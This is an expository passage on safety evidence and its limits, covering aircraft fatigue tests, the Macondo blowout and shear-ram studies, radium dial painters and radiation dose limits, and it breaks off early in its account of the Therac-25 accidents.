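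The accident showed that an old aircraft can lose the protection that its designers demonstrated when it was new. In 1998 the FAA began to require evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking would not occur during a new type's intended life. *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) required manufacturers to give airlines damage-tolerance data for repairs and alterations to parts vulnerable to fatigue, because a repaired fuselage differs from the one the manufacturer tested. A 2010 rule requires manufacturers to state how many flights or hours their evidence covers, and bars airlines from flying an aircraft beyond that limit. This partly restored the age limit of safe-life design, which now supplements inspections and backup structure.

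### Whether a test resembles service

John Downer's *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010) uses the Aloha accident to argue that some technological failures do not result from errors that anyone could have foreseen, even in principle. Downer calls these failures epistemic accidents, which happen because a reasonable belief about the technology turns out to be false. Engineers must judge which features of real flight matter enough to reproduce in a test. They can check that judgement with more tests, but each of those requires a similar judgement. By this reasoning, stricter testing can reduce such accidents but cannot rule them out, and it cannot prove the one-in-a-billion failure rates that regulators later sought for aircraft systems.

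Before the Comet accidents, de Havilland's engineers recognised that "every test is to some extent a compromise", because a laboratory can seldom reproduce all the conditions of service and engineers do not always know what those conditions are. They hoped to make up for this with calculation and experience, but in 1952 nobody had experience of a jet airliner's cabin.

Engineers can use what they find in service to correct their tests, so the tests do not have to match real conditions the first time. The FAA describes the Comet as the aircraft from which the industry learned how pressurised fuselages fatigue. It concludes that test specimens must represent production aircraft and that tests should err on the side of caution. For example, the engineers at Farnborough tested an aircraft from the airline's fleet, compared its failure with wreckage recovered from the sea and allowed for the loads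 they had omitted.

This reply is persuasive for aircraft, because inspectors can often find cracks before anyone is hurt. It also makes Downer's example less convincing. In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. It also criticised the FAA for not requiring inspections of all the joints that Boeing had proposed to check. Inspectors had found and repaired small cracks in the same aircraft the previous autumn. The Comet fits Downer's category better, because most experts believed that a strong cabin would also be durable, and no earlier jet airliner had given them reason to doubt it.

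## Deepwater drilling with unproven emergency equipment

Oil companies began drilling in the deep Gulf of Mexico with emergency equipment that many of them had never tested on the pipe they were using. On 20 April 2010, that equipment failed at BP's Macondo well, where the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing its work, and eleven people died.

### How crews keep a well under control

Oil and gas far underground are under high pressure. Drillers hold them back with mud, a dense fluid that fills the well and the riser, the wide pipe between the rig and the seabed. The pressure at the bottom, in psi, is 0.052 × the mud's density in pounds per gallon × the depth in feet. Using round figures close to those for the Macondo well, 18,000 feet of mud at 14 pounds per gallon exerts about 13,100 psi, enough to hold back oil at 12,000 psi. If the crew replaces the top 8,000 feet of mud with seawater,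 at 8.6 pounds per gallon, the pressure drops to about 10,900 psi. The oil will then flow into the well unless something else stops it.

To keep oil and gas from escaping up the well, the crew lines it with steel casing and pumps cement down the inside and up into the gap between the steel and the rock. If the cement leaks, the crew still has the blowout preventer, a stack of valves several storeys high on top of the well. Some of the valves close around the drill pipe. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that cut through the pipe and seal the well. Drilling mud, cement and the blowout preventer together are a form of defence in depth.

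Drilling mud, cement and the blowout preventer are all harder to manage in deep water. Mud that is too heavy fractures the rock and leaks away, and the range between too light and too heavy is narrower where seawater replaces thousands of feet of rock. The same limit restricts the weight of the cement, which nobody can inspect directly. On a fixed platform in shallow water, the preventer usually stands on deck, where mechanics can reach it. Under 5,000 feet of water, only remotely operated vehicles can reach it, and raising it for repair takes days.

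### Ixtoc and the move into deep water

In 1978 Shell installed a platform in just over 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf. By 2003 companies were drilling there in 10,000 feet, and the deep Gulf was producing more oil than the shallow Gulf. The safety record that seemed to justify this move came mostly from wells in shallow water. The former regulator Elmer Danenberger writes on his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, that companies drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters in the 25 years before 2010 without a death from loss of well control. Counting only deaths also leaves out blowouts that killed nobody.

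An earlier blowout had shown how hard it was to stop a well flowing at the seabed. In June 1979 the Mexican state oil company Pemex lost control of Ixtoc I, an exploratory well in about 160 feet of water. According to WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004), the crew had reportedly pulled the drill pipe out too quickly without replacing the lost fluid. They closed the shear rams, but the preventer then contained drill collars, heavy thick-walled pipes that the blades could not cut. Pemex pumped in steel and lead balls and lowered a steel cone over the leak, then regained control through relief wells, which it drilled to meet the first well far underground. By the time the flow stopped in March 1980, about 140 million gallons (3.3 million barrels) had escaped.

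The accident led manufacturers to develop rams that could cut thicker steel. But the industry didn't build a device that could close a deepwater well after its preventer had failed. In 2010 BP tried a steel dome and a "junk shot" of debris, much as Pemex had, at about 30 times the depth.

### The shear-ram studies of 2002 and 2004

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling in the United States until 2010, paid for two studies of whether shear rams could cut the drill pipe then in use. WEST Engineering Services' *Mini Shear Study* (2002) reviewed 14 recently built or upgraded rigs. Only seven had tested their rams on their own drill pipe, and five of those cut and sealed it at the surface. When the study accounted for the extra pressure at each rig's maximum water depth, one of those five failed and another had too little data to judge, so only three of the six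 rigs that could be assessed passed.

Six rigs are too few to give a precise pass rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The 2004 study stated the result as three rigs out of 14, which makes it look worse than it was, because seven of the other 11 had never run the test. Still, nobody had good evidence that the emergency equipment would work on most of the 14 rigs.

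The standard test was too easy. It called for five-inch pipe of a fairly weak grade, with no pressure in the well and no tension in the pipe, while deepwater crews were using thicker and stronger pipe. Newer steel was also more ductile, meaning it stretched further before breaking, and one new pipe needed almost 2,000 psi more to cut than an older one of the same specification.

Manufacturers could estimate the force required with a formula:

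force = 0.577 × yield strength of the steel × cross-sectional area of the pipe wall

A five-inch pipe with a wall 0.362 inches thick has about 5.3 square inches of steel. If the steel yields at 135,000 psi, the formula gives about 411,000 pounds as the force needed to cut it. A 6⅝-inch pipe of the same grade, with a wall 0.522 inches thick, has about 10 square inches of steel and needs about 780,000 pounds. The 2004 study lists a common preventer that could exert 717,000 pounds of force at its normal operating pressure, which by this calculation is enough to cut the first pipe but not the second.

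The formula also underestimated the force in some tests. WEST Engineering Services fitted a better equation to the manufacturers' data, but the results were so scattered that the safety margin for the strongest grade alone came to about 153,000 pounds. Blind shear rams could not cut a tool joint, the thick threaded connection between two lengths of pipe, regardless of the calculated force.

The 2002 consultants knew of no rule requiring a blowout preventer to be able to cut the pipe in the well. By July 2003, MMS required operators to submit information showing that their shear rams could do this. But the MMS engineer who approved Macondo's drilling permit testified in May 2010 that he had not asked for this proof. Ignorance of the research is unlikely to explain the omission, since the agency had described it on its own website in *Review of Shear Ram Capabilities* (Minerals Management Service,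 2004). After the blowout, Medred reported in *Blowout preventer problems were known as early as 2002* (2010) that both the industry and the regulator had known the device might fail.

### Reliability data and the plans for Macondo

Crews tested preventers often, but mostly by closing them and checking that they held pressure. Montgomery (1995), a consultant who studied preventers for seven Norwegian operators, had criticised the belief that equipment is good if it passes a pressure test. Such a test checks the seals but provides almost no evidence that the preventer can cut pipe. In the 1990s, at the industry's request, the regulator reviewed whether companies could test every 14 days instead of every seven (Minerals Management Service, *Blowout Preventer Study*, 1997), and it later allowed the longer interval. In 2006, WEST Engineering Services found that when a preventer failed a test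 at its full rated pressure, companies commonly lowered its rating.

In June 2010 the New York Times described a confidential 2009 study by the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas (DNV) for Transocean, the owner of Deepwater Horizon. DNV looked at some 15,000 wells and found 11 cases in which a deepwater crew had lost control and used the preventer's shear rams. The crews regained control in six. This sample is also small, but the cases were actual blowouts, and the success rate was close to the one on WEST's test stands.

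If the preventer failed, BP would have to rely on its spill-response plan, in which it claimed it could call on enough equipment to recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. When a spill did occur, skimming vessels recovered about 3% of the oil. The plan also listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife. In April 2009 MMS exempted BP's exploration plan for Macondo from detailed environmental review, under a policy from the 1980s that treated drilling in most of the Gulf as low-risk. BP had told the agency that a spill was unlikely, so neither side examined closely what would happen if one occurred.

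### 20 April 2010

Shortly after midnight on 20 April, the contractor Halliburton finished pumping cement to the bottom of the well, more than 13,000 feet below the seabed. Halliburton had lightened the cement with nitrogen bubbles because the rock was fragile. Its laboratory had found earlier samples of this foamed cement unstable. Later that morning, because the pumping seemed successful, BP sent home a team that could have checked the cement with acoustic instruments, but the cement did not seal the well.

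In the evening the crew ran a negative pressure test. They replaced some of the mud with seawater, so that the pressure in the well fell below that of the oil, and watched for a leak. When they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it rose again, eventually to 1,400 psi. They repeated the test on a narrower pipe connected to the same well and saw no flow for 30 minutes, which contradicted the first result. Someone suggested that heavy mud pressing on a rubber seal had caused the 1,400 psi, and the BP and Transocean staff accepted this and declared the test a success. Neither MMS nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test.

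At about 8 p.m. the crew began to pump out more mud. Within an hour oil and gas were entering the well. From about 9 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe rose while the pumps ran at a constant rate, although it should have fallen as seawater replaced the mud. The crew were also moving mud between tanks, which made it harder to notice that more fluid was leaving the well than entering it. They reacted at about 9:40, when mud spilled onto the rig floor. By then gas was already in the riser, above the preventer, where closing the valves could not stop it. The crew sent the flow through a small separator instead of overboard, and gas spread across the rig and exploded at about 9:49.

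The crew had closed valves around the drill pipe, but the well continued to flow. The explosion then cut off the preventer's electrical power, control signals and hydraulic supply from the rig, a common-cause failure. Losing all three should have made the blind shear ram close automatically. Investigators disagree about whether the ram failed to close that night or closed without sealing the well.

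### Four explanations for the last failure

BP published its own investigation in September 2010, before the preventer had been examined. DNV examined it for the government after it was recovered and reported in March 2011. Transocean's report followed in June 2011, and the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, published its analysis in 2014.

| Investigator | When the shear ram probably closed | Why the well stayed open |
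|---|---|---|
| BP | 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it | A weak battery and a faulty valve had disabled the automatic system on the 20th; the reason the ram later failed to seal was still unknown |
| DNV | Probably 22 April | The flow had forced the pipe upward until it buckled, and part of it jammed between the ram blocks outside the blades |
| Transocean | 20 April, automatically | Pressure from the well had bowed the pipe partly outside the blades |
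| Chemical Safety Board | 20 April, automatically | A pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe had buckled it, so the blades punctured it without sealing the well |

BP mostly blamed maintenance, which was Transocean's job, while Transocean mostly blamed the force of a well that BP had designed. The other two investigators had less at stake, and both concluded that the pipe was off-centre. They disagreed about the automatic system. One of its two control units had a weak battery, and the other had a miswired valve, whose two coils should therefore have cancelled each other out. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the system worked because a second flat battery had disabled one of the coils.

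WEST's studies had mainly examined whether the blades could push hard enough. At Macondo the pipe's position mattered more, but the standard test could not show its effect, because testers hung a short piece of pipe vertically and could guide it to prevent bending. The first recommendation in DNV's report, published by the present regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), was to study how pipe buckles. According to a report posted by BSEE (2023), every study of shear rams after the accident had left out flowing oil and gas, although a ram in a real blowout has to close against them.

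### Capping the well

BP stopped the flow on 15 July, after 87 days, by lowering a set of valves called a capping stack onto the failed preventer and closing them. In September it used a relief well to seal Macondo permanently. Government scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels had left the well, of which BP had captured about 800,000. In January 2015 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found that 4 million barrels had left the reservoir and 3.19 million had entered the Gulf. Nobody had measured the flow directly for most of the 87 days, so both totals depend on models.

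Oil companies then paid for capping stacks to keep ready, and the government refused deepwater permits to operators without access to such equipment. In July 2012 Shell and the industry's containment company lowered a capping stack onto a test wellhead under nearly 7,000 feet of water. The exercise showed that they could transport, attach and operate the stack at that depth, but not how it would perform on a well that was blowing out.

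### American rules from 2010 to 2026

In October 2010 the US government began to require an independent third party to certify that a rig's shear rams could cut its drill pipe. A second rule required operators to have a safety management system, a documented way of identifying hazards, controlling changes, training staff and auditing the results. The government also broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which had collected oil revenue while regulating the companies that paid it. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over offshore safety regulation in 2011.

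BSEE's 2016 well-control rule combined scattered requirements and strengthened those for blowout preventers and well design. It originally gave operators several years to install a mechanism that would position the whole pipe within the preventer's cutting blades. By the time BSEE revised the rule in May 2019, it had granted about 1,700 waivers, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The revision left most of the text unchanged but relaxed provisions such as those on real-time monitoring. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) argued that a new testing method would check a critical part without wearing it out. Environmental groups sued, alleging that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule.

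In August 2023 the Interior Department (2023) announced another revision of the rule, and BSEE said the 2019 version had weakened some safety provisions. The revision required blowout preventers to be able to close and seal the well at its maximum expected surface pressure at all times, with some exceptions. Operators had to start investigating a failure within 90 days and report it to both BSEE and a designated third party. *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October* (Gaudet, 2023) also lists changes to the requirements for dual shear rams and a 72-hour limit for submitting test results. Danenberger, however, warned that the proposed version might make the standard for preventers less rigorous.

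The 2023 rule was still in force in late 2026, but BSEE had proposed loosening it. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 23 February, operators would have 120 days to begin a failure investigation, would report failures only to the third party where BSEE has designated one, and would submit the qualifications of independent certifiers only on request. The changes would save the industry very little, about $434,000 over ten years by BSEE's estimate, and BSEE would receive less safety evidence automatically. BSEE appears not to have issued a final version.

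In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore areas. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that critics complained this reversed a key reform made after the blowout. *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) describes an August proposal to ease the Arctic rules on monitoring blowout preventers and on keeping containment equipment and relief rigs available. However, BSEE's regulatory agenda (2025) included updating the management-system rule to a newer industry standard with additional risk-management strategies.

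### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

Britain had changed its approach two decades earlier, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988 workers on the North Sea platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. The night crew didn't know this and started the pump. Gas leaked and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. Government inspectors had visited the platform a month before and found little wrong.

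Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that checking compliance with detailed rules was not enough. Under regulations adopted in 1992, each operator had to write a safety case identifying the hazards that could cause a major accident and showing how it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. The operator could not operate the installation until the Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over offshore safety from the energy ministry, accepted the case.

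The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon found some evidence in favour of the European approach. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. But most such deaths come from falls, lifting accidents and similar events, so they are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. The two regions also differed in ways other than their safety rules.

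Leaks of oil and gas are better evidence, because disasters like Piper Alpha begin with a large leak. The more serious leaks on British installations fell by roughly half in the decade or so before 2009, then rose from 61 to 85 in a year. Britain began recording leaks systematically only after Cullen recommended it, so there are no comparable figures from before safety cases.

An accepted safety case can also stop matching the installation it describes. Between 2004 and 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that maintenance was widely neglected, including on equipment that the safety cases depended on. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case was based on the assumption that decades of flying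 had shown the aircraft to be safe, and that it missed the hazard that caused the fire.

A safety case for Macondo would have required the companies to argue in advance that the shear ram would work, and a competent reviewer would have asked about WEST's results. That might have led to stronger rams or a better test of the actual pipe. But the reviewer could also have accepted a case based on the standard shear test, which uses straight pipe and a well that isn't flowing, without anyone considering a bent pipe in a blowout.

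## X-rays, radium and the evidence of injured people

Doctors began using X-rays in 1896 and radium a few years later. Unlike oil companies, which could have tested their shear rams on the right pipe before anyone was hurt, these doctors had no test for a cancer that might appear decades after exposure. Scientists therefore based the first radiation limits on injuries to patients, operators and factory workers.

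### Quick burns and slow cancers

According to Idaho State University, Thomas Edison and two other experimenters reported eye irritation, probably from eye strain or ultraviolet light rather than X-rays. But other people developed skin damage resembling bad sunburn. In late 1896 the American physicist Elihu Thomson exposed the little finger of his left hand to an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days. The finger swelled, stiffened and blistered, which convinced Thomson and some others that X-rays could injure people.

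Thomson's experiment worked because a burn appears within days or weeks, but cancer takes years to appear. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes for Edison, had both arms amputated and died of cancer in 1904. Other operators developed cancers around the same time. An operator who had worked for three years without a burn couldn't tell whether a cancer had already begun.

Doctors misjudged radium in the same way. *Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994) describes how Frederick Proescher, who directed a radium producer's laboratory, injected 34 patients with it. In 1913 and 1914 he reported that people tolerated doses of up to 1,000 microcuries well, and he estimated the lethal dose at 60,000. (A microcurie of radium weighs about a microgram.) From decades of later records, Rowland concluded that a woman injected with 1,000 microcuries had a 30–50% chance of developing cancer of the bone or head.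 The cancer would appear between five and more than 50 years later, so Proescher's patients may well have seemed healthy for as long as he watched them.

### The dial painters

Radium mixed with zinc sulphide makes a paint that glows in the dark. During the First World War a company in Orange, New Jersey, later called the U.S. Radium Corporation, employed up to 250 young women to paint watch and instrument dials. They shaped their brushes to a fine point with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time.

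Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, later estimated that lip-pointing could have put 500 milligrams of paint a day into a worker's mouth. He based this on a week's worth of the cloths that painters at another factory used to point their brushes. By one government investigator's estimate of the paint's strength, that much paint contained 2.5 microcuries of radium. The gut absorbs about a fifth of the radium, so a painter would absorb about 100 microcuries in 200 working days. Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so some of it settles in the bones and irradiates them for the rest of the person's life.

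In 1924 a dentist, Theodor Blum, described an unusual disease of the jaw in a dial painter. The company asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard and his colleagues to survey the plant. According to the company's president, Drinker reported in June 1924 that radium "looked suspicious" and that he could find no other direct cause. The company cited litigation and asked the researchers to delay publication, and their paper did not appear until 1925.

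The company also hired Flinn, who concluded in 1926 that the industry posed no hazard, although he noted that five painters had died of causes he couldn't determine. By 1928 he had changed his mind. The company's president was still arguing that the firm had hired many people unfit for other work as an act of kindness, and that the public now blamed radium for all their ailments. A sickly workforce would have more deaths, so this was a reasonable objection to relying on the death count alone, but it could not explain why the workers were radioactive.

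### Martland's evidence

Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of Essex County, supplied the physical evidence. In June 1925 he performed an autopsy on the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, and found radium in several organs. He then examined a dying dial painter, Sarah Maillefer, with an electroscope, an instrument with a metal leaf that stands out from its support when charged. Radiation makes the surrounding air conduct electricity, so the charge leaks away and the leaf falls faster. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, explains that Martland and the paint's inventor, Sabin von Sochocky, placed the instrument 18 inches above her chest to detect gamma rays. They also tested her breath for radon, the gas that radium produces as it decays. After her death, Martland burned samples of her bones to ash to estimate their radium content.

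In 1929 Martland and a colleague reported two bone cancers (sarcomas) among 15 women whose deaths they attributed to radium. By 1931 he had counted five among 18 workers from the Orange plant who had died. Normally, fewer than one person in 1,000 ever develops such a cancer, so chance could not plausibly explain these cases.

Martland's list of victims was not perfect. In 1969, researchers exhumed a worker who had died in 1922, before the investigation, and found almost no radium in the remains. Rowland suggests that gamma rays from radium elsewhere in the plant may have caused that death.

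### The 1928 settlement and Eben Byers

In 1927 Grace Fryer and four other former dial painters sued the company. Fryer had left in 1920 but did not see Blum about her jaw until 1924. By the time they sued, the time limit for such claims had passed, which gave the company a legal defence. That October, doctors exhumed the body of Amelia Maggia, a painter who had died in 1922 and whose two sisters were among the plaintiffs. It contained 48.4 micrograms of radium.

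Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had once worked for the company, tested the five women's breath and found that the electroscope's leaf fell at least twice as fast as normal. The company's lawyer pressed her for an exact quantity, but her test could show only that radioactivity was present. In April 1928 the company's experts found no radium in the women. The two sides settled the case on 4 June, and the company admitted no liability. That November the medical physicist Gioacchino Failla joined the company's scientists in retesting the women and found all five radioactive.

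Companies continued to sell radium as medicine after the settlement. Eben Byers, a wealthy Pittsburgh businessman and sportsman, drank Radithor, a bottled water containing radium, for several years. American law did not require its seller to show that it was safe. Byers had drunk about 1,400 bottles when he died in 1932 with a decayed jaw, a brain abscess, anaemia and pneumonia. According to Coursey, the American Medical Association had approved radium preparations for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932.

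### The tolerance dose for X-rays

Early safety advice for X-ray operators was to use shields and keep their hands out of the beam, but it included no maximum dose. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a tolerance dose, an amount he thought a worker could receive without harm. A historical presentation published by the NRC gives his figure as one-hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, spread over 30 days. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed one-tenth of that skin-reddening dose in a year. The two limits are close, since Mutscheller's comes to about 12% of a skin-reddening dose a year.

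Doctors could see reddened skin without special instruments, but it was a poor measure of dose. The dose needed to redden skin varied with complexion and age, and by one definition it had to redden the skin of only 80% of patients. More seriously, a limit set well below the dose that burns skin might still allow cancer. Mutscheller's evidence was the apparent health of X-ray workers in well-shielded rooms, few of whom had been exposed long enough for a slow-developing cancer to appear.

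In 1934 the international radiation protection commission set a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day, the roentgen being a unit of how much X-rays ionise air. Mutscheller's rule gives the same limit, 6 roentgens in 30 days, if 600 roentgens redden the skin. An American committee chose 0.1 a day, but it measured the dose in air instead of at the body's surface, so the two limits were nearly equivalent in practice. According to *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the American limit later applied to workers on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

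### One-tenth of a microcurie

The limit for radium inside the body was based on better measurements. In a federal survey of dial painters in 1929 and 1930, a typical measurement could be wrong by 0.3 micrograms. During the 1930s Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a more precise method. He measured the radon a person exhaled, used gamma rays to measure the radon that decayed inside the body, and added the two to calculate the amount of radium.

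By 1940 researchers had reliable measurements of the radium in 27 people's bodies. In 1941, as war increased demand for luminous dials, a committee that included Martland, Flinn, Failla and Evans reviewed these cases for the National Bureau of Standards. The seven people with 0.5 microcuries or less had no symptoms, while the other 20, who had between 1.2 and 23 microcuries, all did. The committee set the limit at 0.1 microcuries, a fifth of the upper figure for the group without symptoms and a twelfth of the lowest amount found in anyone with symptoms.

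Seven healthy people are weak evidence on their own. Even if a third of all people with that much radium eventually fell ill, there would be about a 6% chance of finding seven who were all well. But the limit contained a further margin. Most of the 27 had carried their radium for 20 years or more, and the body gets rid of most of what it absorbs. Scientists later fitted a formula to hospital patients who had received known injections:

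fraction remaining = 0.54 × (days since intake)⁻⁰·⁵²

After 20 years, about 0.5% of the absorbed radium remains. Someone with 0.5 microcuries left then might have absorbed nearly 100. The committee compared these remaining amounts with a limit that workers must never exceed, even just after exposure. Rowland estimates that this added a safety factor of 10 to 100.

The final choice was also a moral judgement. Coursey reports that the nine committee members chose a level they would be comfortable with if their own wives and daughters were the workers. They left this reasoning out of the published guidance.

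Animal tests would have been a poor substitute for the human cases. In 1944 Evans and his colleagues found that rats needed 150 times as much radium per unit of body weight as people did to develop the same chronic symptoms. Evans later suggested using animals only to compare substances, so that the dial painters' injuries could help set limits for materials that had not yet injured anyone. If plutonium proved ten times as harmful as radium in dogs, regulators could provisionally assume the same ratio in people and set the plutonium limit at a tenth of the radium limit.

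### The long-term study

Researchers tracked down former dial workers, patients and radium chemists until the US government ended the project in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the people they had measured for radium were still alive. Of the 2,383 people measured, 64 developed bone sarcomas. The researchers ranked everyone by the amount of radium absorbed into the blood, giving extra weight to radium-228, a more harmful form. All 64 cases were among the 282 people with the highest intakes, a rate of 23%, and there were none among the other 2,101.

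Among people with bone sarcomas, the lowest radium intake was 100 microcuries, in a woman who began painting dials in 1918. Doctors found her cancer in 1981, 63 years later. Factories stopped the practice of pointing brushes with the lips in about 1926, and Rowland reports no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the industry after 1925. This is strong evidence that the change prevented most of the harm, although confirming this took decades of follow-up.

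Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, showed how radium affects people at the doses they actually received, without extrapolating from rats. But researchers measured many women because they were already ill and identified others only after they had died, so the sample was not random. In a 1983 analysis of 1,468 female dial painters, 42 had bone sarcomas, or 2.9%. When the analysts counted only the 1,257 who had survived at least two years after their first measurement, to exclude women measured because of a cancer, 13 cases remained, or 1.0%. This restriction reduced the bias but also excluded real victims.

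### A threshold or a proportional risk

The absence of bone sarcomas at low intakes suggests a threshold dose below which radium does not cause this cancer. The main alternative is the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the extra risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is.

Evans thought that cancers took longer to appear at lower doses, so that below some dose, which he called a practical threshold, a person would die of something else first. In 1974 he reported no tumours among 503 people whose skeletons had received less than 10 grays (a measure of absorbed radiation energy), compared with a rate of about 28% at higher doses. Rowland found that the timing of bone sarcomas did not support Evans's explanation, but a threshold could still exist for another reason.

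In 1970, S. G. Goss tested a proportional model that predicted 3.4 tumours among 406 people with low doses. None had occurred. If the model was right, the chance of seeing none was about 3%. Many scientists would reject a model on that basis, but Goss did not think the result was strong enough to do so.

A steep curve can also look like a threshold. The 1983 analysis fitted the full group of dial painters best with this formula:

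risk = (C + βD²) × e^(−γD)

D is the radium intake, C is the natural cancer rate, and β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The last factor reduces the predicted risk at very high intakes, where radiation may kill people before they can develop cancer. Because the extra risk depends on the square of the intake, a tenth of the intake carries about a hundredth of the extra risk. A straight line also fitted acceptably for the smaller group that excluded women measured because of their cancers, so the shape of the curve depended partly on which people the analysts included.

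After researchers corrected their intake estimates, Rowland found that the square of intake no longer fitted the data, but a power of 3.15 did. At that power, a tenth of the intake would carry about one fourteen-hundredth of the extra risk. A model with a threshold at 79 microcuries also fitted, and he concluded that a threshold was "as good as any other" hypothesis for bone sarcoma. A later Argonne National Laboratory paper, *Bone sarcoma in humans induced by radium*, stated that the induction of bone sarcoma now appeared to have a threshold.

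More data of the same kind would probably not settle the question. In 1985 researchers used a proportional model to estimate the effect of small amounts of radium in drinking water. It predicted nine bone sarcomas over the lifetimes of a million people, in addition to about 750 from other causes. Chance alone would typically move the number of cases up or down by about 27, so nobody could detect the extra nine.

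Support for the linear no-threshold (LNT) hypothesis comes mostly from other kinds of radiation and other cancers. *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* (Klos and Rentetzi, 2026) traces the idea to the geneticist Hermann Muller, who argued from fruit fly experiments that any dose could cause inherited mutations. Later studies of atomic-bomb survivors and nuclear workers found that cancer rates rose roughly linearly with dose, though the evidence is less certain at the lowest doses. Radium in bone emits mainly alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre in tissue. A threshold for the rare cancer they cause there would not prove that gamma rays have a threshold for leukaemia or lung cancer.

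### The American reconsideration of 2026

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, as the linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes, reducing exposure is worthwhile even below the legal limit. For about 50 years American rules have therefore required exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In his 2025 order to rewrite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, President Trump told the agency to reconsider both ALARA and LNT. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said the existing model lacked a "sound scientific basis".

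E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that a draft of the new rule would drop LNT. The version the NRC (2026) announced in July would keep LNT and the main dose limits but abolish ALARA. Employers would instead have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) adds that LNT would apply more narrowly. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the rule would raise the limits on doses from released radioactive material.

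*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying, "We're just removing the ambiguity." The agency argues that its limits are well below the doses associated with health effects. Supporters of a threshold can also point to the dial painters' death records. Among 1,301 women who started work before 1930, 85 died of radium-induced cancers, but the 724 deaths from all other causes were slightly fewer than the 755 expected.

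In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind LNT while discarding the principle that follows from it. This is persuasive as a criticism of the proposal's logic. Under LNT, 100 rem of radiation is commonly estimated to add about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. A worker who received the annual limit of 5 rem would then add about 0.25 points each year, and one whose employer kept the dose to 0.5 rem would add a tenth of that. An employer might reasonably decide that the lower dose costs too much to achieve, but under LNT it cannot claim that the higher dose is harmless.

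Nieh does not expect major changes at existing reactors, and current licensees could keep their present programmes. The NRC had planned to finish the rule in November 2026 but appears not to have issued it by early December. If doses rise after ALARA ends, workers' radiation badges could show the increase within a few years. Any additional cancers might take decades to appear and could be too few to detect.

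## Accident reports on the Therac-25 and the assurance of medical software

Six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 were enough to reveal a dangerous design in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, though only after people outside the manufacturer had investigated. Researchers had needed to follow dial painters for decades to learn what radium did to them. Most of what is publicly known about the Therac-25 accidents comes from Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they compiled from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

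### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to high energy. In electron mode, for shallow tumours, magnets swept the narrow beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, for deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that gave off X-rays, and a filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that this mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In its third position, a mirror and a lamp showed staff where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

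If the beam came on at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the wrong position, a concentrated stream of electrons could hit the patient. Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with hardware interlocks, devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner. Both models added a computer to a machine that already worked without one, and both kept the interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left many of the safety checks to software, some of it reused from both earlier models.

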